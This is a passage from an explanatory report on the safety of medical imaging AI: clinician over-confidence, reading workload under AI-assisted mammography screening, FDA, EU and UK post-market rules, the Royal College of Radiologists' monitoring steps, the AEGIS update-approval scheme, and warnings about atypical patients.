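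Experiments with ordinary AI answers suggest that AI may also make readers more confident when they are wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then reread them with an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain part of the increase. A study of early tooth decay, *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, found that AI support raised confidence in both right and wrong assessments. Among students and general dentists, it also narrowed the difference in confidence between right and wrong assessments, so their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The difference remained clearer among dental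 radiologists.

### How much work disagreement creates

British screening already has a form of deferral. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues used the stored mammograms to calculate what would happen if Google's system replaced the second reader:

| Reads | Two human readers | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 249,916 | 133,943 |
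| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total, counting each arbitration as five reads | 288,616 | 195,983 |

The AI saves 115,973 ordinary reads, and the extra arbitration uses up about a fifth of that saving. Reading time still falls by 32%, which is a large reduction. But some services let radiographers do ordinary reads and not arbitration, so the extra work may go to different people from those whose reading is reduced.

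A badly set threshold makes this worse. At service 1, the AI's recall rate was 4.6 points higher under the first threshold than under the second, which could add up to 46 arbitrations per 1,000 women, or about 1.7 hours of work at the study's estimate of 132 seconds each. Replacing the second reader saves about 7 hours per 1,000 women, so the wrong threshold alone could use up about a quarter of the saving.

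Fixed rules create further work. The system could not process about 7% of the stored examinations, for reasons such as breast implants or extra views, so two human readers would still have to assess them.

### Rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and their possible effects. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new submission. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), these can include retraining the model or making it compatible with new devices, so a plan could cover a future scanner. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025 and is not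 binding, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026).

The FDA's database of adverse events, which covers devices after approval, is poorly suited to detecting the problems in this section. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which found that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event. The FDA also does not require diverse datasets for validation, according to Derek Nguyen, a Duke University radiologist quoted in an undated Healthcare in Europe article. This may be out of date, but it is consistent with the FDA summaries examined earlier, few of which gave any information on subgroups.

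Fang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were few guidelines on how to tell users that a model's confidence is low. They made the same point in a May 2026 brief. In it, they also asked policymakers to consider making performance monitoring a condition of deployment, and suggested that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in its accreditation of hospitals' AI.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting data after a product goes on sale, under a written surveillance plan. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the regulation does not explicitly distinguish AI that changes over time. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include any AI medical device that an outside body must assess under the Medical Devices Regulation. The Act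 allows some changes planned in advance without a new assessment, but Afdideh and colleagues stress that the EU has no full equivalent of the FDA's change plans. The duties they describe cover risk management, data, monitoring and records, but do not include a per-case uncertainty score.

Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the EU finalised its Digital Omnibus on AI that year, extending the AI Act's deadlines and relaxing some of its requirements.

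On 6 October 2026, the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. Lawrence Tallon, head of the medicines and devices regulator, said AI devices would need constant monitoring after approval, according to Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026). The government plans to publish a draft timetable by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027. The recommendations include wider use of change plans, authorisation in stages and possibly "model cards" with product information for users, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

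| Rules or advice | Status in late 2026 | Uncertainty score for each case |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Non-binding guidance in force | Few guidelines on communicating low confidence, according to Fang and colleagues |
| EU device and AI law | Binding, with some AI Act deadlines extended | Not among the duties that Afdideh and colleagues describe |
| British commission's proposals | Accepted, with details to come | Not yet settled |
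| Royal College of Radiologists | Professional guidance since March 2026 | Absent |

### The Royal College's four steps

The Royal College of Radiologists gives British hospitals the most practical advice of the four, in four steps.

1. **List every AI product in use**, with its maker, version and installation dates. British law has required this since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The college recommends including other AI devices too.
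2. **Decide what to monitor.** The college suggests how people use the AI, whether it processes the right images on time, and how accurate it is.
3. **Collect data.** Hospitals should audit the AI's answers against pathology results or patient outcomes where possible, track how often it disagrees with radiologists, and compare its results across scanners and image-processing software. They should also watch for changes in the patient population.
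4. **Act on problems**, by reporting incidents to the regulator, asking the vendor to recalibrate or retrain the model, and sharing findings with other hospitals. The college advises particular vigilance after any change to the AI, the scanners or the image processing.

These steps would probably have caught the problems in London and Scotland, but they are less suited to catching rare errors. In the college's example, an AI for collapsed lungs disagrees with radiologists on 3% of cases in one audit and 8% in the next, which should prompt a review. With 50 cases per audit, that is a rise from one or two disagreements to four, which could easily be chance. Detecting such a rise reliably takes about 325 cases per audit.

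The college's larger audit also counts a case as a true negative if the AI and the radiologist both classified the lung as normal. A collapsed lung that both missed would therefore improve the AI's apparent accuracy. The college's simplest audit reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so it can't detect cases the AI missed.

The college also gives an illustrative example of an AI that moves urgent CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The product was not approved for children, so it did not move up the scan of a child with a brain haemorrhage. The radiographer had seen the abnormality but assumed the AI would flag it, and the diagnosis came several hours late. The department solved the problem by sending every child's scan to the top of the list. This is deferral by a fixed rule, and it needs no uncertainty score because the hospital knows each patient's age.

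### AEGIS: fixed rules for approving updates

Regulators ask manufacturers to control changes but leave open what drop in accuracy should stop an update. Afdideh and colleagues propose AEGIS, a system of rules that answers this with fixed thresholds. Each time the manufacturer retrains the model, AEGIS tests the candidate on a reference set that never changes and compares the newest batch of patients with earlier data. It then makes the first decision in this list whose condition applies:

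- **Reject**, if accuracy is below a safety minimum.
- **Clinical review**, if accuracy is close to the minimum or has fallen too far below a fixed reference.
- **Conditional approval**, if the new patients differ moderately from earlier ones.
- **Approve**, if none of these applies.

AEGIS raises a separate alarm if the version already in use does badly on the new batch or if the new patients are very different. It can therefore both approve an update and raise the alarm, which means the manufacturer should replace the old version soon. If it rejects the update and raises the alarm, the version in use may be unsafe and the manufacturer has nothing to replace it with.

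The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records. The safety minimum for sensitivity was 65%, and the reference was 72.3%. One candidate, with a sensitivity of 70.2%, would have passed a check against the minimum alone, but AEGIS sent it for review because its sensitivity was more than 1.5 points below the reference.

They also tested how many patients it takes to detect a change of hospital. The drift score crossed its lower threshold only 11% of the time with batches of 200 but every time with batches of 500, and there were no false alarms. However, the score for data from the second hospital never reached the higher threshold that sets off the alarm. A change of hospital would therefore set off the alarm only if the accuracy of the version in use also fell, and measuring accuracy requires labelled cases.

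In the imaging test, AEGIS's decisions depended heavily on the choice of thresholds. For a model that outlines brain tumours, AEGIS approved an early version with an average Dice of 0.690. Later versions improved to 0.742, and AEGIS then rejected one that scored 0.723. A tolerance slightly above 0.019 would have reversed that rejection and the four that followed. Dice varied widely between patients (standard deviation about 0.31), so a difference of 0.019 could be chance unless the test set is large or the two versions do well on the same patients. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their thresholds as illustrative and say that real ones have to come from a clinical risk assessment.

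AEGIS has not run in a hospital. It needs expert labels for every new batch, and its drift score doesn't detect a change in how images relate to diagnoses. It also sets aside cases flagged as uncertain or unlike the others until experts resolve them, which could remove the new kinds of patient that would reveal a problem. The researchers acknowledge that a model's average accuracy can stay the same while the cases it is uncertain about change completely, but they leave per-case uncertainty to future work.

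### Warning physicians about unfamiliar patients

The Paragon Health Institute, an American health-policy think tank, proposed in May 2026 that physicians should get a warning when a patient is unlike the people in an AI's development data. Unlike AEGIS, the proposal deals with individual patients. It would also give physicians information they need, since they rarely know who was in the development data. A warning based on age would have helped in the Royal College's example of the child with a haemorrhage.

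Deciding what counts as "unlike" is difficult. Age and sex are in the patient's record and the scanner model is usually in the image header, so software can check them against a list. But manufacturers would have to disclose what their data contained, and many published summaries don't even give the ages of the people tested. A list also can't include a disease subtype that nobody has diagnosed yet. Software could instead measure how much an image differs from the training images, but in the benchmarks this worked better for detecting unfamiliar scans than for detecting wrong answers.

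The warnings could also be too frequent to be useful. Mia had never been evaluated on the Selenia Dimensions, so a warning based on the scanner model would have appeared for all 55,916 examinations in the Scottish study. The warning would have been correct, and its first appearance would have given the hospital a reason to check the threshold. But it would not have helped readers decide which of Mia's results to doubt, because every examination would have had the same warning. A warning about equipment is more useful to whoever manages the AI than to the physician reading each case.

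Warnings about patient groups could be unfair in the same way as deferral. Physicians might ignore the AI more often for patients from groups that are rare in the development data. Those patients would then lose its benefit even where it works well for them. Checking whether this caution is justified requires labelled cases from those groups.
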